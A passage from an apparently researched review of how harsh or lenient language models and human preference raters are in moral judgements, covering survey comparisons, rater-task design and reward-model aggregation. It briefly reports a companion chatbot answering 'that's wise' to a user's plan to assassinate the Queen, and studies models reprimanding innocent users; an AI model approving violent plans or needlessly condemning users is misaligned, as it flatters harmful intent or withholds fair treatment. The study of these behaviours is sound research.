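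The same model can be too harsh about cheating and too lenient about disloyalty by the population's standard. Making it milder across the board would bring its judgements of cheating closer to the population's but move its judgements of disloyalty further away. The comparison depends on a single American survey from about a decade earlier, and people elsewhere might weigh these concerns differently.

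Some models also condemn a person for a judgement much like their own. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate whether a man or a woman who had spoken to air traffic control was the pilot. Both models took into account that most pilots are men. The models then rated someone who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same.

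People in an earlier version of this experiment rated the speaker's fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence at 3 or 4 on seven-point scales. GPT-4o's typical rating was 2. Claude's was 1, the lowest possible, and it gave that score for fairness and justness in all 840 responses. People were also less critical when the speaker made the same kind of guess about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, but the models condemned the speaker in those cases too.

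In a separate test, the researchers told the models they could give the speaker up to 30 cents. Claude gave nothing to a speaker who thought the man was more likely to be the doctor, and 15 cents to one who thought the man and the woman were equally likely. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents, respectively. GPT-4o's harsh ratings therefore had almost no effect on how much it gave, while Claude's came with a penalty.

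### Extreme scores and severe judgements

A model can give harsh ratings simply because it favours the ends of a scale. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 30 actions from 374 Americans and several models, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

| Action | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
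|---|---|---|
| Executing surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 | −4.00 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | +2.56 | +3.70 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | +3.05 | +3.78 |

GPT-4o-mini rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good acts as better. It ranked the acts in almost the same order as people, with a correlation of 0.99. In a study of bad acts alone, its more extreme ratings would have looked like severity.

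Averaging also makes people look milder than many of them are. Participants disagreed widely about the surrendering troops, and any disagreement pulls the average away from the end of the scale. GPT-4o-mini answered −4 all ten times, which may match the answers of many participants and still be far from the average across all participants.

The same study found a more troubling kind of harshness when the researchers changed a few words in each description to alter its meaning. When someone cut off an elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him", people's average rating rose from −2.94 to +0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model also gave a strongly positive rating to a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners, so its ratings reflected familiar wording rather than a general tendency to blame. Such a model could still reprimand a user who describes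 something innocent in words that usually describe a wrong.

### Gentler with users, harsher about others

Chatbots often sound much kinder when the person they are judging is the user. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) told six models about things a user planned to do and recorded whether they responded with praise, criticism or neutrality. Many replies began with phrases such as "That's great to hear!" Peterson also describes a man who told a companion chatbot that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied "that's wise", and the man later broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow. The case doesn't establish whether the chatbot influenced him, but it shows that a chatbot can approve of a user's plan even when the plan is to kill someone.

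Models did not praise every everyday moral choice, and their responses broadly agreed with one another. Peterson found that models had to praise and criticize users a great deal to reflect human moral judgements. A developer who forbids moralizing therefore makes a model match human judgements less closely. For example, a chatbot that stays neutral about a planned theft is less judgemental than most people would be.

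The forum experiment by Isley and colleagues also suggests that models are gentle, since AI replies that told people they were in the wrong were already much milder than human ones. But the experiment left out replies that excused the person asking. A model can be lenient by blaming someone softly or by clearing someone whom most readers would blame, so researchers would need to compare verdicts as well as tone. They would also need to count cases where a model blames someone whom people would excuse, because otherwise ordinary mistakes could look like a lenient bias.

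Models are stricter when the wrongdoer is absent. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a fraud, a burglary or an assault. The offence ranged from minor to critical, and the offender could be anyone from a stranger to a family member of the witness. The researchers asked whether it was right to report the offender, whether people do report in that situation, and whether the model itself would.

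Every model's median rate of answering that reporting was right exceeded 90 per cent. The models predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was a friend or relative, but the models' own decisions stayed close to their answers about what was right. If a chatbot's advice matches these decisions, it will often urge users to report people whom it predicts most witnesses would protect. However, this comparison relies on the models' own predictions, not on the behaviour of a large sample of real witnesses.

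Users' ratings of their own chats could make models gentler towards users than towards absent people. The studies fit that idea, but they differ in models, offences and questions. A better test would describe the theft from the shared jar to one model twice, once as a confession by the flatmate who stole and once as a complaint by the other flatmate.

### Four explanations besides raters

Models could have learned to punish unfairness from their original training text, which includes accounts of the experiments that researchers use to test them. To look for this, Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. A player who wants points should then refuse anything lower. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, earning less each time than it would have by refusing. In the ordinary game, people often reject offers below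 a third of the total. The model's cut-off was close to that, which suggests that it was repeating a pattern from its training text.

Araujo and Uhlig doubt that their models were copying published experiments, because the models' stated reasons rarely suggested it. But they warn that such reasons don't reliably show how a model reached its answer. Bin Tareaf's altered game is a stronger test, because copying and calculating lead to different choices there.

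AI feedback is another possible source of harshness. Vitali and Banaji predicted before their experiment that Claude would be harsher than GPT-4o, because Anthropic trained it on explicit moral principles. For judgements about harm, Anthropic relied mainly on an AI that applied those principles, whereas OpenAI relied on human raters. Claude was harsher, which is some evidence that a model can become harsh without punitive raters. But the two models also differ in their training text, example answers and much else.

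Developers' written rules could explain why models sound gentle in conversation and severe on a questionnaire. OpenAI and Anthropic both now discourage needless moralizing, as described earlier. A rule against lecturing users clearly affects how a model replies to the charger thief, but it gives little guidance when a researcher asks for a number from 0 to 4, and none on whether to take points from a selfish player. Such rules also make a finished chatbot poor evidence about its raters, since later training could hide a preference for condemnation that the chatbot learned from their ratings.

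The wording of a prompt can change a model's severity without new training, as the emotion question did in Liu's experiment. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced anger in Qwen3-4B by describing the emotion in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. With anger induced, the model assigned heavier punishments in legal cases. Sadness and disgust made it reject more unfair offers. Describing emotions in the prompt often had extreme effects, while altering internal activity had smaller and less reliable ones.

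Tak's prompts told the model what to feel, so they don't show that an angry user would have the same influence. But even trivial details of a prompt can matter. When Bin Tareaf listed the two moves in a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Researchers who test a model's punitiveness with only one version of a prompt could easily mistake the wording's effect for a stable trait.

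Some researchers suspect that human feedback makes models too nice rather than too punitive. Llama 3.2 offered the other player 68 per cent of the money on average, and Araujo and Uhlig suggest that RLHF may have taught it to be excessively polite, though they did not test this. Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to make similar moral judgements, which could reflect the influence of each company's raters and fine-tuning. Kirgis accepts that the study can't show which stage of training was responsible.

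### Models before and after training on preferences

Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes many of these uncertainties. Binz and colleagues did this using psychological experiments in which 208,021 people made 25.9 million choices. They measured how well models predicted each choice before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant.

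Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In the Qwen family, the decline in accuracy for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in generation 2 to 0.16 in generation 3.5. Post-training can also improve predictions. Binz and other researchers had earlier fine-tuned a model, Centaur, on human choices, and it became better at predicting choices in experiments it had not been trained on.

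The result shows that post-training moves models away from human behaviour, but not whether it makes them harsher or milder. It also combines several kinds of training, only some of which may have used human ratings. Teo provides a hint about direction, because instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 made larger opening contributions in the public goods game than the base versions did. Instruction tuning affected opening contributions more than any other setting. But more generous players are not necessarily more forgiving, and the comparison did not cover punishment.

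To isolate the raters' contribution, a developer would need to start with a model that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. The developer would make several copies and train each on the same pairs of answers, with the same settings, changing only the choices:

- One copy would learn from the raters' actual choices.
- Another would learn from the same choices, except that a coin flip would decide every pair in which the main difference was how much the answers condemned someone.
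- A third would learn from the choices of an AI judge that applied the developer's written rules.

The coin flips would remove any preference for or against condemnation while leaving the rest of the training almost unchanged. Suppose the starting model condemned the charger thief in 20 per cent of its replies, the coin-flip copy in 22 per cent and the copy trained on raters' choices in 40 per cent. The raters' preference, including any amplification by the training, would then account for about 18 percentage points of the increase. If both copies condemned the thief equally often, the raters' preference would not be the source of the condemnation, even if both copies were harsh. Comparing the AI judge's copy with the raters' copy would show whether written rules produced more or less condemnation than the raters did.

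Each version would need several training runs, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. The tests should include confessions, complaints about absent people and requests to recommend a penalty, and vary the wording and the order of options. The Olmo models, one of the three families that Binz and colleagues tested, are fully open and reproducible, so researchers outside the large companies could attempt this experiment.

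Even a clear difference between the copies would not show that anonymity had made the raters harsh. To test that, researchers would need to have the same raters judge comparable pairs both with and without their names attached, then train one copy on each set of choices.

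## Designing the rating task to detect and reduce punitiveness

How a task asks for judgements can affect how severe people are and how well they agree. Much of the evidence comes from mock juries, which give more consistent answers on a scale with fixed ends than in dollar amounts, and often become more severe after discussion. Nobody has yet tested experimentally whether anonymity makes people who rate AI outputs harsher, though such an experiment would need far fewer judgements than a large preference dataset contains.

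### Shared outrage and erratic awards

American juries can order a company to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish it and are added to any compensation for the victim. These sums can be hard to predict. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes two identical cases against BMW, argued before the same Alabama judge, in which one jury awarded $4 million and the other nothing.

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, examined whether people disagree about how bad a company's behaviour was or only about how much money to award. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each of them ten stories in which an injured customer sued a company. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely it should be punished, both from 0 to 6. A third group set the punishment in dollars.

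The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each case and taking the median. They repeated this many times and measured how closely one set of juries matched another across 28 versions of the stories. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, a less technical account of the same study, report these correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

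| What people were asked for | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Punitive damages in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In one case, the average punishment rating was 5.14 out of 6, yet about 95 per cent of the simulated awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. Sunstein and his co-authors attribute this spread to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit and no agreed reference point. Two equally angry jurors can choose very different sums because one considers a million dollars crushing and the other considers it a small fine.

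The study covered only injuries to customers, and the members of its simulated juries never talked to one another. Exxon, which had an interest in limiting punitive damages, paid for the study.

A developer should still expect raters to agree much less when asked what fine the charger thief deserves than when asked how severe the response should be on a scale from 0 to 6. But a punitive bias that raters share could survive the switch to a rating scale. The correlations compare how juries ordered the cases, so they would be just as high if every juror had been one point too harsh.

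### Discussion among severe raters

In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) compared what jurors wanted before deliberating with what their jury decided, using more than 500 mock juries and more than 3,000 jury-eligible citizens. Juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had favoured at the start, contrary to the common assumption that discussion restrains people who want harsh punishments.

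The researchers call this a severity shift and suggest that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Discussion also made dollar awards less predictable. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a book on about twenty mock-juror and jury experiments, lists larger and more variable awards among the book's main findings.

Discussion raised high ratings of punishment severity and lowered low ones. Discussion among people who rate AI outputs could likewise make them more lenient about a theft they consider trivial, such as a stolen charger, and harsher about an assault that already angers them.

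The comparison with juries gives developers a reason to collect each rater's choice before any discussion. It is imperfect because a jury has to reach one verdict, whereas raters in a chat room can keep their own opinions. Raters who don't understand an instruction could ask a supervisor, who could send the same clarification to everyone without revealing anyone's choice.

### A direct test of anonymity

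Developers' usual checks could easily miss a small punitive bias. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 10 per cent of the labels in a preference dataset at random, and the reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. To test the effect of anonymity directly, researchers could randomly assign raters to three groups:

- Unnamed raters would work under a random code that neither the developer nor other raters could link to a person.
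- Named raters would know that the others in their group will see their names beside their choices once everyone has finished.
- Accountable raters would know from the start that they must justify some choices to a reviewer, but would not know the reviewer's views.

The delay in the second group matters because raters who saw one another's choices while working could copy them. Raters in the third group would be both identifiable and required to explain their choices. To separate these two effects, the researchers might add a fourth group whose reviewer knows their names but never asks for reasons. This group would also most closely resemble ordinary paid raters.

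All raters would judge the same pairs of replies. In one set, the two replies would match in facts, advice, length and clarity and differ only in tone. In the charger case, both might tell the user to pay the shop, but one would call the theft a bad mistake and the other would call the user contemptible. Another set would keep the tone constant and vary only the recommended penalty. Independent readers should check that nothing else differs, and the software should randomize which reply appears first.

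The researchers would also need some pairs in which one reply is plainly wrong, to measure how carefully people are working. Suppose named raters choose the condemning reply 30 per cent of the time and unnamed raters choose it 35 per cent of the time. Anonymity may have made people harsher or more careless. Carelessness could produce the same increase because random clicking moves any result towards 50 per cent. If unnamed raters also missed more of the obvious errors, carelessness would be the more likely explanation.

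A week later, the same raters would judge the pairs again, privately and without time pressure, to give their considered view. Some would change their minds for no particular reason. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and faced some of the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial choices, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. On uncontroversial choices, they did so at most 1 per cent of the time in the larger of the paper's two studies.

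The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number. Suppose 600 of 1,000 raters first choose the condemning reply. If 75 people then switch in each direction, the total stays at 600, which gives no sign that the first ratings were too harsh. If 120 switch to the measured reply and 30 the other way, the total falls to 510, which suggests that some raters had been harsher than they would endorse on reflection.

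### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose the condemning reply wins 50 per cent of the time in one group and 55 per cent in another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 judgements

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The middle term measures how much yes-or-no choices vary by chance, and the 0.05 is the difference between the groups. Detecting a three-point difference would require about 4,350 judgements per group, and a difference of that size would be enough to matter in the earlier calculations of how training amplifies a preference.

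The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but a rater who is severe once is likely to be severe again. The correction that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to raters who share a workplace also works for repeated judgements by one person. It multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. Nobody knows the correlation for condemnation, so the table shows two possible values.

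| Judgements per rater | Raters per group if ρ = 0.1 | Raters per group if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 10 | about 300 | about 580 |
| 20 | about 230 | about 520 |
| 50 | about 180 | about 490 |

Asking each rater for more judgements soon stops helping, especially if raters are consistent. Researchers would do better to recruit more raters, and to use many different pairs so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual stories.

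### Asking a clearer question

Developers can try some remedies before running this test. The simplest is to ask raters the question the developer wants answered, such as "Should the reply criticize this person?" Balagopalan and colleagues found that asking directly for a judgement can produce more lenient labels than asking only for facts. But a rater who wants thieves condemned can still say that the reply should criticize them.

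The question should also make clear whether raters are to apply their own standard or a written one. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) compared these approaches on hateful posts. One group gave their personal feelings and tried to disregard what other people might think, while another applied written criteria and tried to disregard their own feelings. A developer needs the first kind of question to find out how punitive raters are, and the second to get a chatbot to follow a policy against moralizing.

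Annotators find written rules more helpful when the rules are clear and complete. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), 56 per cent of annotators who received clear rules said the instructions helped a lot, compared with 43 per cent of those who received vague standards and 40 per cent of those who received incomplete rules. These figures don't measure whether the instructions made anyone less harsh. Detailed rules also have a drawback, because ratings that follow them closely reveal little about what raters themselves believe.

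Developers could also ask raters separately how wrong an act was and what should happen next. A rater could then call the theft plainly wrong and recommend only repayment. The mock-jury research gives some support for separating these questions, since people wanted heavier punishment when the injury was worse, not only when the behaviour was more outrageous.

But the two scores may be nearly the same. In the simulated juries, punishment ratings matched outrage ratings almost as closely (0.86) as they matched other juries' punishment ratings (0.89). Concrete options such as repayment, a warning or a police report would make it harder for raters to give the same score twice without thinking. The question about the response should probably come first, because people in the *Outraged AI* experiments punished more after rating their feelings.

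### Written reasons and reference examples

Asking raters to explain their choices might make them think harder, but their explanations can be unreliable. Wu had 50 people from Prolific compare pairs of AI replies and explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed every one of theirs.

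One participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. People may be more alert when they care about the subject. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the choices concerned moral or political attitudes. Still, a developer can't assume that a rater who calmly explains choosing the condemning reply is giving their real motive.

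Written reasons are a more promising way to change the choice itself. In experiments by Lerner and colleagues, unrelated anger influenced people's judgements less when they expected to account for them. Raters should therefore know in advance that they may have to explain themselves, and Wu suggests having them state their criteria before they choose an answer. This takes longer, and raters may still tailor their reasons to please the reviewer.

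Reference examples address the problem of judging each case alone. In the mock-jury study, people who saw only one case tended to place it near the middle of the scale, so a petty theft could look worse than it would beside a burglary, and a grave assault could look milder. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) argue in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* that people who judge cases in isolation produce "a pattern of outcomes that they would themselves reject" if they could see it whole.

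Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade had earlier proposed that juries rank a new case against a fixed set of examples. A developer could likewise show raters suitable replies for cases involving a stolen charger, a burglary and an assault. However, examples can pull everyone's judgement in the same direction. The 1997 paper cites an experiment in which mock jurors' awards depended partly on how much the plaintiff had demanded. If the developer's sample reply to the charger thief is too stern, the examples could create the shared bias they were supposed to prevent. Giving different raters different sets of examples would show how much the examples influence ratings.

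### Breaks and mixed recruitment

Breaks from distressing material might stop anger at one wrongdoer from affecting the next rating. No study has shown that breaks make AI ratings less punitive, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour soothing replies instead. Their proposed audit could help settle the matter by using timestamps and the share of sensitive prompts in a rater's recent work to check whether preferences drift during a session or after upsetting material.

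Developers have good reason to offer breaks for the raters' own sake, whatever the effect on the data. They should avoid giving all the disturbing prompts to a few people who seem able to cope, because the model would then learn how to respond to abuse and violence mainly from those few raters.

Recruiting raters from several communities could dilute the norms of any one of them, but the effect depends on which groups a developer mixes. In the Texas study, men and women, several ethnic groups and people on different incomes ranked the cases almost identically by deserved punishment. Women gave slightly higher punishment ratings than men, by 0.37 points on a 0-to-6 scale. Balancing groups within a population like this would change the results very little.

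Recruiting raters from several countries could make more difference, because societies varied widely in the punishment games. It could also make the average rating harsher, and a mixed group may still share a bias.

### How naming raters could backfire

Even if anonymity does make people harsh, putting names on ratings might not help, because Kurzban's observers punished more when somebody knew what they had done. Named raters might condemn a cruel user to show colleagues that they disapprove of cruelty, even if they would prefer a calmer reply in private.

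Names also make it easier to see what a group approves of, and people adjust their morals to match. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told participants how common various behaviours were. Participants judged a behaviour more moral after learning that it was common and less moral after learning that it was uncommon. They changed their views about what was moral for other people more readily than for themselves. Raters also judge how others behave, so those who see that most colleagues chose the condemning reply could come to believe that condemnation was right.

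Raters who fear losing the work will try to guess how severe the company wants them to be, and a bonus for agreeing with an expert would reward correct guesses. The resulting ratings may follow the company's policy well but be nearly useless as evidence of what people value.

Raters would lose privacy too. They judge conversations about sex, religion, politics and crime, and a leaked list of their names and choices could expose them to harassment at home or punishment by their governments. People with the most to fear might refuse the work, which would make the remaining raters less representative.

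A developer can check raters' work without revealing their names to colleagues. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares expert checks with a method that shows each rater some pairs twice. On three of the paper's four datasets, an expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 choices per rater to reliably tell careful work from careless. Many of the pairs were close calls on which careful people could disagree. Repeating pairs avoids this problem because it compares raters only with themselves, and the developer can identify raters by random codes instead of names.

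Consistency checks are a poor way to detect severity, because a rater who always prefers the condemning reply will pass them easily. Removing inconsistent raters can also make the remaining data harsher. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that the more consistent half of raters in the PluriHarms data scored prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

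The consistent raters may have been right about the harm, and calling a prompt harmful is different from wanting to condemn its author. But a developer who screens raters for consistency should compare, before and after screening, how often raters prefer replies that condemn the author.

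## Combining ratings from harsh and lenient raters

Some raters will be harsher than others however well a developer designs the task, and the developer has to combine their ratings into one training signal. Statistical methods can correct for a rater who is harsher than the rest, but they can't detect harshness that all the raters share, and they can discard views that deserve consideration.

### Separating a rater's severity from an answer's quality

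Language examiners know that a candidate's mark depends partly on who reads the essay. *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, a chapter by Thomas Eckes (Council of Europe, 2009), analyses 18 raters of essays written in a foreign language. The raters had extensive training, but the gap between the harshest and most lenient was still about a third as wide as the gap between the best and worst candidates.

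The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989, estimates severity and quality together:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that a rater gives an answer score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next score down. The answer's quality is θ, the difficulty of the criterion (such as accuracy or tone) is δ, and the rater's severity is α. τ_k is how hard it is to reach score k from the score below. Each extra unit of severity multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 0.37. If an average rater is equally likely to call a reply "good" or "fair", a rater one unit harsher will choose "good" over "fair" 27 per cent of the time.

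This simplified example of the correction uses points instead of log-odds. Two of three raters score each reply to the charger thief out of 10. The flippant reply jokes about the theft.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cara | Raw average | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning | 8 | – | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Flippant | 7 | 3 | – | 5 | 5 |
| Measured | – | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The condemning reply has the highest raw average. Ben scored the flippant reply four points lower than Ana did and the measured reply two points lower than Cara did. Cara scored the condemning reply two points lower than Ana did. These gaps are consistent with Cara being average, Ana being two points too lenient and Ben being two points too severe. Subtracting two from Ana's scores and adding two to Ben's gives the measured reply the highest average.

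The correction depends on raters scoring some of the same replies. If Ana had scored only condemning replies, and Ben and Cara only measured ones, nobody could tell whether Ana was lenient or the condemning replies were good. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests collecting perhaps three to five ratings per answer and making sure raters' assignments overlap.

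The researchers applied the model to scores that 15 raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, which OpenAI collected for early research on RLHF. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of the summaries written by people. One of these systems had been scored by unusually severe raters. The researchers call this a proof of concept. They had to fit the model separately for each source, which makes comparisons between sources less reliable.

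Giving each rater a single severity score is often too simple. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that a rater's severity may vary with who they are judging, and that most models ignore the order in which raters work. Researchers can add a term for a rater who is harsh only about theft, but they need enough ratings on that subject to estimate it.

### A bias that every rater shares

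The Rasch model estimates each rater's severity relative to the pool, and analysts usually set the pool's average severity to zero. Suppose Ana and Cara each gave the condemning reply two extra points because they enjoyed seeing a thief scolded, and Ben would have done the same. Ana's score would rise to 10 and Cara's to 8. The gaps between raters would stay the same, so Ana would still be classed as lenient and Ben as severe. The condemning reply's adjusted score would rise to 8, ahead of the measured reply, and the scores would fit the model perfectly.

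Detecting this kind of error requires an outside standard. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, distinguishes methods that compare raters with one another from methods that compare them with an external criterion, such as scores agreed by experts. A developer could check for punitive bias by comparing ratings with one of the standards of excess described earlier, such as users' views or its own written rules.

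An outside standard can show whether a whole group of raters is harsh or lenient. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or dehumanizing. Fitting the Rasch model to these answers alone could only rank the nine models against one another. The researchers then fixed the comments' scores at values derived from more than 11,000 human annotators. By that standard, all nine models were more inclined to see hatefulness than the median person.

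A developer who replaced human raters with a panel of such models could therefore get stricter labels without seeing any disagreement among the models. But the human scores are only a reference point, and the human raters could share a bias too. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to rate content as hateful.

### Four ways to combine ratings

After any correction for severity, the developer still has to combine the ratings. Four common methods suit different cases.

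| Method | A case that suits it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Careful raters score two replies 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | The means are 4.4 and 5.4, while both medians are 5 |
| Median | Four raters recommend penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 2 out of 6, and a furious fifth recommends 6 | The median is 1, while the mean is 2.2 |
| Majority vote | Five independent raters, each right 70 per cent of the time, say whether a reply misstates the law | The majority is right 84 per cent of the time |
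| Pooled pairwise fitting | Reply A beats B in 60 per cent of comparisons, B beats C in 60 per cent, and nobody compares A with C | The Bradley–Terry model predicts that A would beat C 69 per cent of the time |

The mean gives a furious rater extra influence. The median removes that influence, but it would also remove the influence of a lone rater who had noticed a danger that the others missed. A majority vote treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous verdict and magnifies a shared bias. If anger left each of five raters, judging independently, right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 32 per cent of the time.

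Developers rely on pooled fitting because it makes good use of scattered comparisons. Its weakness is harder to see because it involves a voting rule that few developers choose deliberately.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that fitting one set of Bradley–Terry scores to many people's choices ranks the answers by Borda count, the voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating each alternative. The proof assumes that the developer samples all pairs of answers equally often and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

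This rule responds to how consistently raters choose an answer, which can differ from how much they care. In the earlier 70/30 example, the severe minority won because it chose much more consistently than the lenient majority. If the lenient raters had always chosen the measured reply, the condemning reply would have won only 27 per cent of comparisons.

A majority with little at stake can therefore outvote a minority with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and vote against answers that mention a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which saves most users a little time but deprives poorer students of information they badly need.

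When there are more than two answers, the reward model can also score a minority's favourite highest, even if a majority prefers another answer to all the rest. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank the measured reply first, the condemning reply second and the flippant reply last. The other 40 per cent rank the condemning reply first, the flippant reply second and the measured reply last. The measured reply beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. The condemning reply beats the measured one 40 per cent of the time and the flippant one every time, an average of 70 per cent, so the reward model scores it highest.

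If the developer had left out the flippant reply, the measured reply would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists related faults of the Borda count: it can reject an answer that would beat every rival head-to-head, and adding similar options can change the winner.

Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer the flippant reply to the condemning one, the condemning reply's average would fall to 40 per cent and the measured reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

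The mathematics is older than AI training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces it to work by Zermelo that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered independently. Recent research has examined when the result holds and how developers might change it:

- *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) emphasizes that the fitted scores depend on which pairs the developer collected. In the example above, the measured reply would win if nobody compared the condemning reply with the flippant one.
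- *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that training respects majority preferences if a single person labels each comparison. It also cites a method of reweighting comparisons that guarantees respect for majorities in some simplified models.
- *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that a reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers it. The proof concerns models that score answers by adding up weighted features, which are much simpler than the reward models behind chatbots.

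### Detecting hidden disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, which hides any disagreement about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of scores instead. In one version, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a wide spread. The statistic r² summarizes a whole dataset by giving the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves. The rest comes from factors that aren't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had.

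They tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The reward model detected the conflict between the two instructions without labels showing which one the raters had followed.

The researchers then judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, so controversial answers did worse. They tested this with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. Another version of the method, using cautious scores, preferred it 13 per cent of the time, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

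Cautious scoring could also penalize a condemning reply that only severe raters like. But it would do the same to a justified warning that some raters found unpleasant, and it wouldn't detect a punitive preference that all the raters shared, because their ratings would be close together.

The method also can't establish which kinds of rater disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers, not just choices between pairs. A developer who suspects that a minority of raters are harsh should therefore ask some raters to rank several replies to the same confession.

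### When a quality filter makes ratings harsher

Removing inconsistent raters can make data harsher, as it did with the harm ratings Ghafouri and colleagues studied, but the effect may be smaller than their figures suggest. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Their figure of 18.6 per cent for changed verdicts may combine these two counts. Removing the less consistent half would also raise the average harm score by only about half of the 13-point gap between the two halves.

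Nobody has shown that the harsher labels were better. The prompts had no agreed correct scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

Some of the lenient ratings look like mistakes. One rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, then gave 0 to essentially the same request in different words.

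However, the filter measured how much a rater's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. Someone who gave every prompt about theft 90 would look consistent, while someone who gave 10 to a shoplifter's confession and 90 to a request for help with a robbery could look inconsistent, despite making a sensible distinction. The filter may therefore have favoured people who condemn a whole subject over people who consider each case.

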